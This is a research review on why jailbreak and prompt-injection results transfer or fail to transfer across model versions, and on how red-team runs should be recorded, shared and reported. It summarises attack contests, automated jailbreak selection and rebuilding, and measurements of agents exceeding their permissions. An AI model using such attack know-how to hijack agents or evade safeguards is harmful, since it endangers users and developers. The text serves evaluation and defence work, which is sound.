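An attack may depend on accidental features of the model it was found on. Training involves random choices, so two models trained by the same procedure can differ. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compares twelve such models on 3,212 jailbreak prompts. Only 151 prompts (4.7%) worked at least nine times in ten on every model, and 215 (6.7%) worked at most one time in ten on every model. The remaining 89% had middling success rates or varied from model to model.

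Complete reversals, in which a prompt worked at least 90% of the time on one model and at most 10% of the time on the other, were rare. In a larger experiment with 25 training recipes, they occurred in about 0.2% of cases for two models from the same recipe and 0.4% for models from different recipes. Differences in success rate are usually smaller. Even so, a developer who retrained a model without deliberately changing anything would find that some saved attacks worked less often and others more often.

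In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) found very little transfer under a stricter definition of success. The attacks came from a public contest in which people tried to make a simulated bank's payment agent send money to the wrong recipient. Uchibeke replayed them on 14 models from eight developers. At the middle three of the contest's five levels, the agent could pay only approved recipients, and an attack succeeded if money went to anyone else. When Uchibeke sent only the final message of each attack, ten of 2,809 attacks succeeded, each on exactly one model.

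These attacks may have been weak against every model rather than suited to one model's quirks. Uchibeke ran each attack once per model, and the responses were partly random. If an attack has a 1% chance of success on each of the 14 models and succeeds at least once, there is about a 94% chance that it succeeds on only one. Replaying each of the ten attacks many times on every model would show which explanation is right.

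When Uchibeke sent each attacker's full sequence of messages, 73 attacks succeeded on at least one model. Of these, 33 worked on only one model, 39 on two to four, and one on five. Most of the successes used one technique, which appeared in 103 attempts from eight sessions of the contest and worked on seven of the models. The 73 attacks are therefore more like variations on a few findings than 73 separate findings.

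The definition of success strongly affects how much transfer a study reports. At the fourth level, 809 of 1,293 prompts led all 14 models to request a payment, but those payments went to the approved recipient, so the policy allowed them. A tester who counted every payment request as a success would have reported almost universal vulnerability.

Lenient judges also inflate transfer rates more than they inflate the results of the original search. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), a study of four generations of Google's open-weight Gemma models, found that counting every non-refusal as a success overstated harmful responses by a factor of two to three on the source model and six to 16 on other generations. Real successes are rarer in transfer tests, so false ones make up a larger share of the total.

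### Attack strength and similar representations

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tried to predict which attacks transfer between models. They combined 33 jailbreak strategies with 313 harmful requests and ran the 10,329 attacks on 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They sampled ten responses to each attack from each model, and a judge scored every response from 0 to 1. An attack's strength is its average score on the source model. It succeeds on another model if at least one of that model's ten responses scores 0.5 or higher.

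They also measured how similarly two models represent text internally. Each model read the same 10,000 harmless prompts, and the researchers recorded the list of numbers that it had computed for each prompt about four fifths of the way through its layers. For every prompt, they found the 100 other prompts with the closest lists. If G₁ and G₂ are the sets of these neighbour links in the two models, then

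similarity = |G₁ ∩ G₂| / |G₁ ∪ G₂|.

Two models that share 50 of the 100 neighbours of every prompt have a similarity of 50/150, or about 0.33. Values above 0.5 were rare.

An attack's strength on one model was always a good guide to whether it would succeed on a highly similar model, but only sometimes for a less similar one. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. This result is about how predictable transfer is, not how common it is. Even if only 2% of attacks succeed on a second model, strength on the first can predict transfer perfectly, provided those 2% are the strongest attacks on the first.

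Angell and colleagues then deliberately made models more similar. They trained a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" from another family, using the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions and the student's own refusals of harmful ones. In one of three pairs, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three, attacks that were strong on the student worked better on the teacher than before. Because the researchers changed the models, this is stronger evidence than a correlation. But the training may have changed the student in other relevant ways, and transfer did not rise exactly in step with similarity.

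These results suggest that old attacks are more likely to work on a new version of a model if the developer keeps the same base model (the model before it is trained to follow instructions and refuse requests). *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* also found signs that reliable jailbreaks transfer more often between models with the same base. This is still a conjecture for commercial models, because outsiders can't inspect their internal representations and often don't know whether two versions share a base.

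### Changes that the developer makes

Developers also train their models on attacks that testers report. For instance, the organisers of the arena gave participating developers the attacks on their own models, and OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) write in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* that successful jailbreaks change as providers add known ones to their safety training. They trained a detector on the first month of a dataset from 2023, and the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

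That rise shows that the jailbreaks in circulation changed, but safety training may not have been the reason. Most of the jailbreaks in the dataset are random draws weighted by votes on a public website, so changes in which jailbreaks were popular would have had the same effect. A developer could measure the effect of training directly by training the new version on a random half of the reported attacks, keeping near copies in the same half, and then testing it on both halves. If the attacks left out of training fail just as often as the others, something else is responsible.

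New filters can stop an old attack before it reaches the model. In Uchibeke's test, the providers' input filters blocked 582 evaluations, 538 of them on GPT-6 Astra. Nobody knows how many of these attacks would otherwise have succeeded. The arena's organisers asked providers to turn such filters off, so filters are an unlikely explanation for Gemini 3 Pro's lower rate. System prompts also affect results, as Beyer and colleagues found when they ran an attack without one.

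Changes to the software around a model seem to have smaller effects, at least in the one direct comparison here. *ASEval* (2026) compares results from the same attacks before and after an upgrade of the agent platform OpenClaw, whose developers had tightened its isolation and begun to mark tool outputs as untrusted. One measure of risk fell by 4 percentage points with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, while two measures rose by 1.8 and 3.1 points with Qwen3.5-35B. Differences this small could be due to chance.

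The evidence on reasoning modes is mixed. Kimi K2 failed on 30% of the arena's attacks with thinking and 35% without. The true gap is probably a little wider, because participants had found 211 of the attacks on the thinking variant. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which covers an earlier competition, reports a marginal benefit from reasoning for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a negligible one for o3-mini. Testers can't assume that turning on reasoning will block old attacks, but they need to record the setting because it sometimes makes a difference.

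A tester who uses a model alias may not notice that the version behind it has changed. Google and Anthropic both document that some of their aliases switch to different model versions over time, as *Silent Updates* (2026) points out.

### Recorded dialogues and old scaffolds

Two further causes are plausible, but the evidence for them is mostly indirect. One is that the messages in a recorded conversation may no longer match the target's replies, as with the expert's saved dialogue in the earlier example. In Uchibeke's results, forbidden payments occurred in 10 evaluations with the final message alone and in 130 with the full sequence, so earlier messages can matter a great deal. But the results don't show how many attacks failed because of this mismatch.

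To measure this, a tester could run each conversation on the new version in three ways: with the old model's replies left in place, with the new model's own replies to the same messages, and with an attacker who may reword each message to fit the new replies. If the attacker often succeeds where the fixed messages fail, the mismatch explains many of the failures, although some of the gain may come from the attacker's extra freedom.

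The other conjecture is that a scaffold built for an older model may contain instructions that compensate for that model's weaknesses but don't help its successor, or make it perform worse. The new version could then score below its actual ability on a capability test, or look safer than it is because the attacker's scaffold no longer suits it. Starace's finding that the same scaffolds affected different models differently makes this credible. Testers could check it directly by tuning one scaffold to each version and running both versions with both scaffolds.

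A new version may also resist an old attack because it recognises the test. The researchers couldn't rule this out in the AISI reruns.

### Weaknesses that survive

There is also good evidence that models share weaknesses. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a competition held in March and April 2025, in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded more than 60,000 times. When the organisers tried attacks used on one model against the others, models from the same developer tended to fail on the same attacks, as with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

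The organisers then selected 4,700 of the attacks and ran them on 19 models. The models failed on 20% to 60% of the goals with one attack per goal, and most failed on nearly all of them with ten. The attacks also worked well on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, the two models that had not been in the competition.

This is compatible with low transfer rates for individual attacks. If each of ten saved attacks has an independent 16% chance of working on a new model, at least one will work 83% of the time. Similar attacks tend to fail together, so the true figure is probably lower. Still, Gemini 3 Pro's 16% in the arena means that about 430 attacks worked, or roughly ten per scenario, on a model that no participant had attacked.

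Some attacks are also unusually general. In the arena, one group of 63 nearly identical attacks covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) suggest in *REPRO* that attacks survive version updates. They observed that attacks their automated search found on Grok-2 "often succeed" on Grok-3 and Grok-4.1 with minimal adaptation, but they say they did not measure this systematically. Because the attacks were adapted, the observation also mixes transfer with new search. And when they compared three judges on responses from five targets, agreement was lowest for a Grok-4.1 model, where all three gave the same verdict on only 61% of responses. The observation is a reason to run a systematic test, but it can't support a transfer rate.

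The Gemma study measured attack transfer between generations of one model family and found rates of only 1.4% to 7.9%. This doesn't refute the evidence of shared weaknesses from the 2025 competition. An automated search evolved the Gemma attacks against one model at a time, whereas people in a competition can reuse ideas they know to be general. Two generations with the same brand name may also have less in common than two models a developer released a few months apart.

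### "The old attacks fail, so the new version is safer"

A low transfer rate alone does not show that an update made a model more resistant to attack. The old attacks must still work on the old version, or their failure on the new one is not evidence that the update helped. They must also represent what attackers will try next, which they seldom do, because an attacker who sees an old attack fail will usually change it.

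In the Gemma study, attacks rarely transferred between generations, so reusing old attacks would have made each new model look much safer than the last. But when the researchers ran a new search against each generation, three times each, the average success rate was 19.0% for Gemma 2, 33.7% for Gemma 3 and 12.3% for Gemma 4. Gemma 3 was easier to break than Gemma 2 in all three runs, although the researchers caution that three runs can't establish statistical significance. Gemma 4 was the hardest to break overall, but misinformation attacks still succeeded 52.8% of the time.

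*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) suggests that even a minor update can either improve or worsen a model's resistance to attack. A panel of judges confirmed 620 harmful responses from Claude Fable 5 and 1,282 from Fable 5.1, even though Fable 5.1 faced only half as many attack families. These are counts, so they give only a rough comparison. The study advises operators not to apply one version's safety assessment to the next.

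Adapting old attacks can take little effort, as the wide gap between original and adapted injections in BrowseSafe++ suggests. An attacker can also learn which known attacks suit a new model without writing any new ones. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that chooses among 70 published jailbreaks and learns from each result. On OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, it raised the success rate by around 40% compared with the jailbreaks that were strongest on average across models. NIST likewise concludes that evaluations of agent hijacking need to be adaptive, because a system can resist known attacks and still have other weaknesses.

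The argument is sound for attackers who can't or won't adapt. Many people copy a popular jailbreak and give up if it fails, and the transfer rate is a reasonable measure of the risk from them. A new version that blocks old attacks also forces more determined attackers to do some work. A developer can fairly claim these benefits, but "resists previously published attacks" is a much narrower claim than "safer".

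### Three rates to report

To separate these possibilities, a tester comparing two versions should report the replay rate on the old version, the transfer rate to the new version, and the success rate of a fresh search on the new version. Suppose a search against version A reached 60 of 100 goals, and the tester saved one successful attack for each goal reached. The table shows four possible results. The first two rates are shares of the 60 saved attacks, and the third is a share of all 100 goals.

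| Replay on A | Transfer to B | Fresh search on B | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 15% | 55% | B blocks the old attacks but is about as easy to break |
| 60% | 15% | 20% | B is more robust against this attacker |
| 20% | 15% | 55% | Most of the old attacks were unreliable, and little has changed |
| 60% | 55% | 60% | The old weaknesses remain |

A tester who reported only the transfer rate could not tell the first three rows apart. The fresh search must use the same attacker, budget, stopping rule and judge as the search against A, or the 60% is not a valid comparison. If the attacker kept notes or strategies from the first search, the report should say whether it could use them in the fresh one. With 100 goals, a fall from 60% to 55% could be due to chance, so it is not evidence of improvement, but a fall to 20% is.

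The transfer rate should cover the same attacks as the replay rate. For the transfer from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, that means using only the 344 attacks found on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The arena's 16% for Gemini 3 Pro is not this rate, because it includes attacks found on all 13 models. A fresh search on Gemini 3 Pro would supply the third figure.

Of the three, the replay rate takes the least effort to measure, but it is also the easiest to lose, because nobody can replay an attack on the old version once the provider withdraws it. Testers should therefore replay each attack several times soon after finding it and store the results, even if they don't expect a new version soon.

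## Run records, withheld material and attempts at reproduction

A saved attack is of little use later unless the tester also saved the target's settings and the failed attempts. The run record is the file or files that hold a search's settings, attempts, responses and judgements. Because the attempts include working attacks, testers often keep part of the record private, and outsiders can then carry out only some of the four checks.

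### What a run record contains

Two recent formats cover much of what a run record needs. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) proposes a shared format for evaluation results, with fields for who ran the evaluation, the model tested, the text-generation settings, how each metric was calculated and, where available, the output for every test item. Evaluators using *Evaluation Cards* (2026) are also asked to document any changes they made to the elicitation during a run, the differences between runs, and how others can obtain the outputs.

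An adaptive search needs more detail, because each attempt depends on earlier ones. For each run, the tester should store:

- the exact version of the target, with its system prompt, settings, tools and filters;
- the same details for the attacker and the judge, including starting examples and any memory;
- the goals and the definition of success;
- the budget, its unit, and whether the attacker or the target knew it;
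- the stopping rule, and the reason the run actually stopped;
- the code version, software packages, random seeds and dates.

For each attempt, the tester should store:

- its place in the order, and which earlier attempt it developed from;
- the complete input, including earlier turns, and the full response;
- every tool call, with its arguments, its result and anything that blocked it;
- the judge's verdict, score and reasons, and any later correction;
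- tokens, cost and time;
- errors and retries.

### One entry and what it can answer

Suppose a tester gives an email agent 100 goals, each an unwanted tool call, and allows an automated attacker up to 20 attempts per goal. Goal 17 is to make the agent send a message to an address that the user never mentioned. An invented entry might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Run | 14 (versions, settings and budget are in the run's header) |
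| Goal and attempt | Goal 17, attempt 6 of at most 20 |
| Developed from | Attempt 4 |
| Input | Restricted file 17-06, with its digest |
| Response | Stored in full; the agent tells the user that it has summarised the inbox |
| Tool calls | Read inbox: completed. Send message to outside address: blocked by the permission filter |
| Judgement | Failure, because no message left the mailbox |
| Tokens and cost | 6,400 tokens, $0.03 |
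| Errors | One time-out, then a successful retry |

A digest is a short code calculated from a file. Any change to the file changes the digest, so the tester can publish the digest of a restricted file and later prove that the file is the original.

With entries like this, a reader can recompute the success rate under another counting rule. The tester counts a goal as reached only if a message leaves the mailbox, and reports 30 successes out of 100 goals. A reader who wants to know how often the agent complied can also count blocked calls as successes, which might raise the figure to 45. The reader can use the same log to compute the success rate within five attempts, or within $1 of spending per goal. A second judge can also assess the stored responses.

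A run can't always be recounted under a stricter definition of success, because the search may have stopped too early. Here the search continued after attempt 6 because no message had been sent, so the log contains both the first blocked call and any later completed one. If the tester had stopped at the first blocked call, nobody could tell whether a later attempt would have got past the filter. A tester who doesn't know which definition readers will prefer should therefore stop only when the strictest one is met and record when the looser ones are met, although this takes more attempts.

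The recount with blocked calls is exact if the attacker learns only whether each attempt succeeded and remembers nothing from one goal to the next, because the search would then have run identically up to the first blocked call under either definition of success. Cutting the log at five attempts is exact only if the attacker didn't plan its search around having 20.

### How Inspect stores logs

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, writes a log for every task. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, the log contains the task and model, the generation settings, the combined results, the token counts, and each sample (test item) with its input, output and score. Failed and interrupted runs also leave logs, so users should check the log's status field before they analyse the results.

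Logs of long agent runs can become very large because every call to the model repeats the conversation so far. Recent versions of Inspect store repeated messages only once and compress logs differently, which together make the logs of typical agent benchmarks about ten times smaller. By default, Inspect keeps the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that return an error. A tester can have it keep all of them, which is worthwhile if someone may later dispute what the provider received. For several providers, Inspect also stores each request's identifier so that the provider can look it up.

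Inspect can also record changes to scores and settings. If a reviewer corrects a score, the log keeps the old value with the reviewer's name and reason, and the software recalculates the totals. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, the technical reference, describes a similar record for settings changed during a run, such as a time limit. From this record, users can reconstruct the settings under which the run ended and see whether someone extended a search halfway through. They can also mark samples as invalid with a stated reason.

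This history helps with honest record-keeping but does not protect against tampering, because the same software lets a user alter a log in other ways and save it. For stronger assurance, a tester can give the log's digest to an outsider as soon as the run ends.

After an interruption, Inspect can keep the completed samples and run only the rest, so one set of results may come from two different days. Rerunning an Inspect log executes the code that the log names. UK AISI warns users to retry only logs they trust, so a team that wants to repeat a stranger's run has to review the code first.

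### What published agent evaluations leave out

Although software can store most of these details, few published evaluations include them. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, reviewed 102 safety evaluations of AI agents from January 2025 to September 2026. They measured, for example, whether agents exceeded their permissions or stopped when a task was impossible. The review found that:

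- 90 did not state whether the agent knew its budget;
- 79 did not distinguish running out of budget from failing;
- 20 released complete step-by-step records, and another six released some.

These counts are approximate. The 79 include evaluations that never mention the distinction, so some researchers may have recorded it without publishing it. For 43 evaluations, Bouke could not determine whether step records were available. Bouke read 67 of the sources in full and the rest in part, so some details may be in pages Bouke did not read. When a second reader checked 30 evaluations, the two readers agreed 73% to 77% of the time on questions such as whether an evaluation separated an exhausted budget from a failure. Whatever the correct answers are in the unclear cases, most evaluations did not separate the two, but the number that released step records could be much higher than 26.

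Bouke uses a simple model to explain why the budget matters. At each attempt, an agent may complete its task, stop safely, break out of its permitted scope, or carry on. If the chances stay constant, the probability of a breakout within K attempts is

F(K) = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)ᴷ],

where e is the chance of a breakout at each attempt and h is the chance that the run ends in any way. Take one agent with a 1% chance of breaking out and a 1% chance of completing the task at each attempt, and another with a 10% chance of each. With an unlimited budget, both break out in half of their runs. Within ten attempts, the slower agent breaks out in only 9% of runs and the faster one in 45%. The slower agent looks much safer, but 82% of its runs were still unfinished when the budget ran out, compared with 11% for the other. A report that records those runs simply as failures hides the explanation.

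If the agent knew its budget and paced itself accordingly, results from one budget also can't predict what would happen with another.

Only 11 evaluations clearly separated blocked attempts from completed ones. In one study that Bouke cites, a model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs but completed them in 41%. The completion rate depends on the environment as well as the model, and looser permissions might raise it.

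An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but a fault in the set-up made the command fail. The model tried to give up seven more times. Recording only that the agent did not stop would also be misleading, so Bouke asks evaluators to record whether the agent tried to stop and whether the software allowed it.

Bouke chose these criteria to suit the statistical model, so an evaluation that fails them can still support a narrower claim, such as that a breakout is possible.

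### Errors that a record can expose

Missing records can also hide plain mistakes. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, audited a prompt-injection benchmark and found four defects:

- The software inserted an attack only if a text field matched one of four fixed phrases. Otherwise it inserted nothing and gave no warning. As a result, 39 of the 43 attacks never reached the agent, but the benchmark counted all 43 as trials.
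- An attack counted as successful if the agent used the tool that the attacker wanted, whatever it did with it. The user's own task often required the same tool, so an agent that ignored the attack and did its job could count as hijacked.
- All scenarios shared a few files and emails, so harmless tasks failed when the files they needed did not exist. The benchmark blamed the defence for these failures, and even reported a high rate of wrongly blocked tasks when there was no defence.
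- The software saved only percentages, so nobody could find the other defects from the results.

Shaw built a corrected version that saves a manifest for every run, recording the model, the defence, the code and package versions, the time and a digest of the test suite. For every scenario, it saves the environment, all tool calls with their arguments and results, anything that blocked a call, the agent's final answer, and whether each part of the success condition held. Before a run starts, it checks that each attack has a valid location and that the agent's task will lead the agent to read it.

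Because the new records were complete, Shaw could score the same 258 attack runs by both rules. The attack success rate was 21.7% under the old rule and 1.2% when the arguments were checked, a difference due entirely to the scoring. Rescoring can't make up for attacks that were never delivered, because there is no record of how an agent would have responded to text it didn't receive.

The most striking correction was to the attack success rate for Llama 3.1 8B, which fell from a reported 62.8% to zero in 43 attacks. The model read the injected text in 41 cases and followed it in none. This comparison is harder to interpret than the rescoring, because the corrected test changed both the attacks and the scoring. The old test had mostly repeated one cruder attack, and the new one does not show how the model would respond to it. Shaw also cautions that none of the attacks adapted to the target,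 so the result is not evidence of robustness. It does show that the original 62.8% was unreliable, and anyone who opened a log with full inputs would have seen that attacks were missing.

### Rebuilding published attacks

When a study's records are unavailable, another team can try to rebuild the attack from the published description. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) automated this work for 30 jailbreaks. One language model planned each program, another wrote it, and a third checked the code against the plan. The researchers had usable original code for 22 attacks and only the papers for the other eight. They tested each attack on the model targeted in its original paper, mostly GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and matched the other settings as closely as they could.

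On average, the rebuilt attacks' success rates were 0.26 percentage points above the published ones. This average is close to zero partly because large differences in opposite directions cancel out. Individual differences ranged from 16 points below to 20 points above, with an average size of 5.7 points. Eighteen attacks came within 5 points of the published rate, and six differed from it by more than 10.

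Chance could explain many of the smaller differences. Two tests of an attack that succeeds 80% of the time, each on 50 independent goals, would differ by about 6 points on average. Chance is less likely to explain the largest differences, and some of those have a known cause. The rebuilt attack that exceeded the published rate by 20 points had more reliable retries than the original, so it was probably stronger. Its result confirms that the target was vulnerable but does not reproduce the published rate.

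The procedure also biased the average upwards. If an attack fell more than 10 points short of the published rate, a more capable programming agent analysed and repaired the code, but attacks that exceeded the published rate received no such review. The repairs reduced the average shortfall of six attacks from 16.2 points to 7.6. Without them, the overall average would still have been close to the published results, between 1 and 2 points below.

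Fang and colleagues tested how much original code helps by rebuilding five attacks with and without it. The average success rate was 66.5% for attacks rebuilt from the papers alone and 86.3% for those rebuilt with the code. The papers reported an average of 77.0%. The code raised the success rates of individual attacks by 5 to 49 percentage points, mostly by supplying details the papers left out, such as default settings, retry rules and output formats. A complete run record would contain many of these details.

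The rebuilt attacks can also be compared with one another, which the original papers did not allow because they used different judges and targets. Fang and colleagues ran all 30 against ten models with the same goals and judge. On GPT-5.1, for example, the success rate averaged 29.5% and ranged from 0% to 94% across attacks.

### Retired targets and unreleased attacks

Rebuilding an attack doesn't help reproduce its published success rate if the original target is gone. Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, audited six papers on prompt injection against agents that operate a browser or a computer. Saban checked whether each paper's exact target was still available in April 2026 and whether the researchers had released their optimised attack texts or the model that wrote them. According to the audit, four of the six had both a retired target and unreleased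 attacks.

Some of the papers in that total had tested several models, only some of which had been withdrawn. The audit's table lists only two papers as not reproducible at all, three as partly reproducible, and one as reproducible through its released attacker. Still, outsiders could not fully reproduce any of the six headline results from the published attack texts. Saban had planned to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a direct comparison with two of the papers, but Anthropic withdrew the model first.

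Saban instead wrote attacks by hand and ran them on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. None succeeded in 140 episodes, which puts the success rate for such attacks below about 2.6%. Only 40 of those episodes used attacks based on the audited papers, and Saban approximated these from the papers' descriptions. Saban acknowledges that the result therefore does not show that the original attacks would fail on the newer models. An automated search also found no successful attacks, but it was limited to five attempts for each combination of task and starting text.

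The 140 episodes exclude a banking task whose correct answer changed during the experiment. With that task included, there were two apparent successes in 158 episodes. The exclusion is reasonable, and readers can assess it because the paper reports both counts.

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe the same difficulty with adaptive attackers. They write that almost none can be rerun when a new frontier model appears, because most researchers withhold the code or the attacking model. They regard the concern about misuse as legitimate. The one exception they found, Meta's open-source Prompt Siren, succeeded in only 2 of 80 scenarios, and more turns did not seem to help. Anyone can rerun Prompt Siren, but its failures reveal little about the target because it is such a weak attacker.

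### A replication that depended on when it stopped

Sometimes another researcher can repeat a whole training procedure because the models and data are public. Bullwinkel and colleagues reported that when an attacker and a defender train against each other, the attacker's texts become less varied. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) tried to replicate this finding in three separate runs with an open-weight attacker and defender.

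Tava measured diversity by converting each attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If d is the average distance between the attacks written for one goal, then

diversity retained = (sum of d after training) / (sum of d before training),

with both sums over the same goals. A value of 1 means no change. Before training began, Tava decided that diversity would count as reduced only if this ratio and its whole 95% interval were below 0.75, and the attacker had also become more successful. The table shows the ratio at each scheduled check.

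| Training round | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Runs that met the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 3 |

Tava decided to end training after round 12 partly because of the budget, and had already seen that the latest measurements were below the threshold in all three runs. The replication would have failed if training had stopped after round 8. The ratio could also rise again, as it had in the first run, where it went from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates. Tava accepts that the choice of stopping point makes the intervals too optimistic.

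Part of the decline may also come from attack length. Longer texts tended to score as more alike, and the trained attackers wrote longer texts. When Tava compared texts of similar length, the final ratios were between 0.68 and 0.72, and all three intervals extended above 0.75 but stayed below 1. The experiment is therefore good evidence that diversity fell, but not that it fell by at least a quarter.

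The study keeps the attacks, the responses and the trained attackers private, and retains digests, software versions and numerical summaries. Another team can therefore repeat the training, but can't check whether people would also find the attacks repetitive, because that would require the private texts. Tava didn't do this check either.

### The case for withholding attacks

Supporters of openness argue that withholding material prevents other people from finding errors. Saban concludes that a paper that reports a high success rate without the attack texts is not reproducible, and asks researchers to release either the texts or the attacking model. Releasing the texts would let others replay the attacks on targets that still exist, but not on retired ones. A second team can attempt an independent replication without the texts or the attacking model.

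The argument for withholding a working attack is that others could use it to misuse the target. A developer can patch a hosted service after a warning, but can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Publishing the attack can also spoil a later test, because a developer may train a new version to resist the published wording without fixing the general weakness.

Withholding code probably does less to prevent others from recreating simple attacks than complex ones. In the experiment by Fang and colleagues, eight attacks had no usable code, and an automated system recreated most of them from a public description. Their success rates differed from the published rates by about 5.2 points on average, and a typical rebuild took less than half an hour. Withholding code was a greater obstacle for attacks with elaborate software, including the one whose success rate rose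 by 49 points when the code was available, but honest researchers also find those attacks the hardest to check.

Researchers have to decide separately whether to publish each part of the record. The settings, budget, verdicts and costs seldom help an attacker, but the exact inputs, the attacking program and responses with dangerous content may. The CRUX #1 team published complete logs for its app-building agent, which is easier to do when the task is harmless.

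### Four ways to share a record

Researchers have several options between publishing a full record and keeping it secret. The table shows which checks each option allows, assuming the original target still exists.

| Arrangement | Replay | Repeated search | Independent replication | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial public release | Only for released attacks | Only if the attacker is public | Yes, by anyone | Yes, from published counts and settings |
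| Sharing with developers or government institutes | By the recipient | By the recipient, if it gets the attacker | By the recipient | By a recipient with access to both targets |
| Controlled access | By approved researchers | By approved researchers, if they get the attacker | By approved researchers | By approved researchers |
| Third-party attestation | By the third party | By the third party, if it gets the attacker | By the third party | By the third party |

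A partial release can include every field except the dangerous ones. The organisers of the prompt-injection arena, for example, published their test kit without most of the attack texts. Shaw released the corrected software and plans to release the attacks and the results for each scenario later. If a release gives the verdict, order and cost of every attempt, readers can recompute rates under other counting rules without seeing the attacks. But they have to trust the verdicts, because they can't read the responses behind them.

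Sharing attack details with the affected developer lets it replay the attack and fix the weakness. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has a *Responsible Disclosure Policy* for serious security vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks that work very broadly. It generally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days unless both sides agree to wait longer. It may also warn other developers whose systems could have the same weakness. The policy handles most other behavioural flaws case by case, partly because some have no quick fix and the public may benefit from knowing about them.

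Transluce may give a developer more detail than it gives the public, but it may also withhold some attack texts from the developer. Transluce can then use those texts to test whether the developer has fixed the general weakness or only blocked the examples it received.

A standard form would make such reports easier to check. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel propose one with fields for the system, the times, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the policies it violates. For harmful outputs, they also recommend including statistics on how often the output appears. These help a developer interpret failed attempts to reproduce the attack. If the reported rate was 5%, there is about a 60% chance that ten attempts would all fail, but if it was 80%, ten failures probably mean that something has changed.

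Longpre and Appel also propose a coordination centre that would send each report to every affected company, since similar systems often share flaws. A flaw report usually contains enough for a replay but not for a repeated search, because the recipient can fix the flaw without seeing the failed attempts to find it. A government institute may want the complete run record, particularly if it compares models from several developers.

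Under controlled access, the holder lets approved researchers study the restricted material on agreed terms. This can support all four checks if the researchers also get the attacker and access to the target. A provider could keep a retired model available for this purpose alone. The main weakness is that the holder chooses who gets access and may limit what they publish. Transluce warns that agreements for privileged access can prevent it from following its own disclosure policy.

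In an attestation, an outside party inspects the restricted record and publishes a statement about it. Suppose a tester reports 300 successful attacks. The outsider compares the files with digests that the tester published earlier, draws 40 successes at random, and finds that 38 meet the stated definition. The public can then estimate that about 95% of the reported successes meet the definition (95% interval roughly 83% to 99%) without seeing any attack. The outsider has to choose the sample because a tester could pick the 40 most convincing cases.

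The attesting party also has to be independent. Longpre and Appel call an evaluator under contract to the developer a second party and reserve "third party" for one without such a contract. By that definition, a paid auditor's attestation is second-party evidence, though the audit may still be careful.

A null result is harder to attest because the outsider can confirm that every attempt in a log failed, but can't tell from that log whether the tester ran other searches and left them out. To rule this out, the tester would have to register each search with the outsider before starting it and hand over every record afterwards.

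## What reporting standards ask for and what published reports disclose

Most readers see a model report, also called a system card, in which a developer summarizes its tests of a new model, or a shorter report by an outside evaluator. They never see the run records, so they can check a result only if the report gives the conditions under which it was obtained. Several groups have listed what these reports should contain.

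### STREAM

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports" (STREAM) because model reports frequently leave out basic details of method. In its o3 report, for example, OpenAI turned a published multiple-choice benchmark on laboratory protocols into open-ended questions. The change made the test harder and more realistic, but readers who know only the original version learn little from a score on the new one unless the report documents the change well.

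The three lead authors each worked separately from an older checklist by a co-author. They then merged their drafts and revised the result with comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people also graded two recent model reports with a near-final version, to find wording that different readers understood differently. Version 1 has 28 criteria in six groups:

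- threat relevance: which dangerous ability the test concerns, and which scores would show that a model has it or lacks it;
- test construction, grading and scoring: the number and type of items, and who or what graded the answers;
- model elicitation: the model version, the safeguards and the techniques used to get the best performance;
- model performance: the scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs;
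- baseline performance: how people did on the same test, or another point of comparison;
- results interpretation: the conclusions, what would have falsified them, and any notable disagreement about them.

The criteria on elicitation and performance matter most for reproducibility. A report that meets them gives the exact model version, the safety measures active during the test, any changes made to the elicitation because of those measures, and a sufficiently detailed account of the elicitation techniques. It also gives the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty, and results under alternative conditions.

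Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows why the item on safeguards is necessary. The two are the same model, but Mythos 5.1 has more permissive safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and only vetted users have direct access to it. Anthropic assessed overall risk on Mythos 5.1, while its statement about jailbreaks concerns Fable 5.1. If the card had used one name for both, readers would not know which results apply to the product they use.

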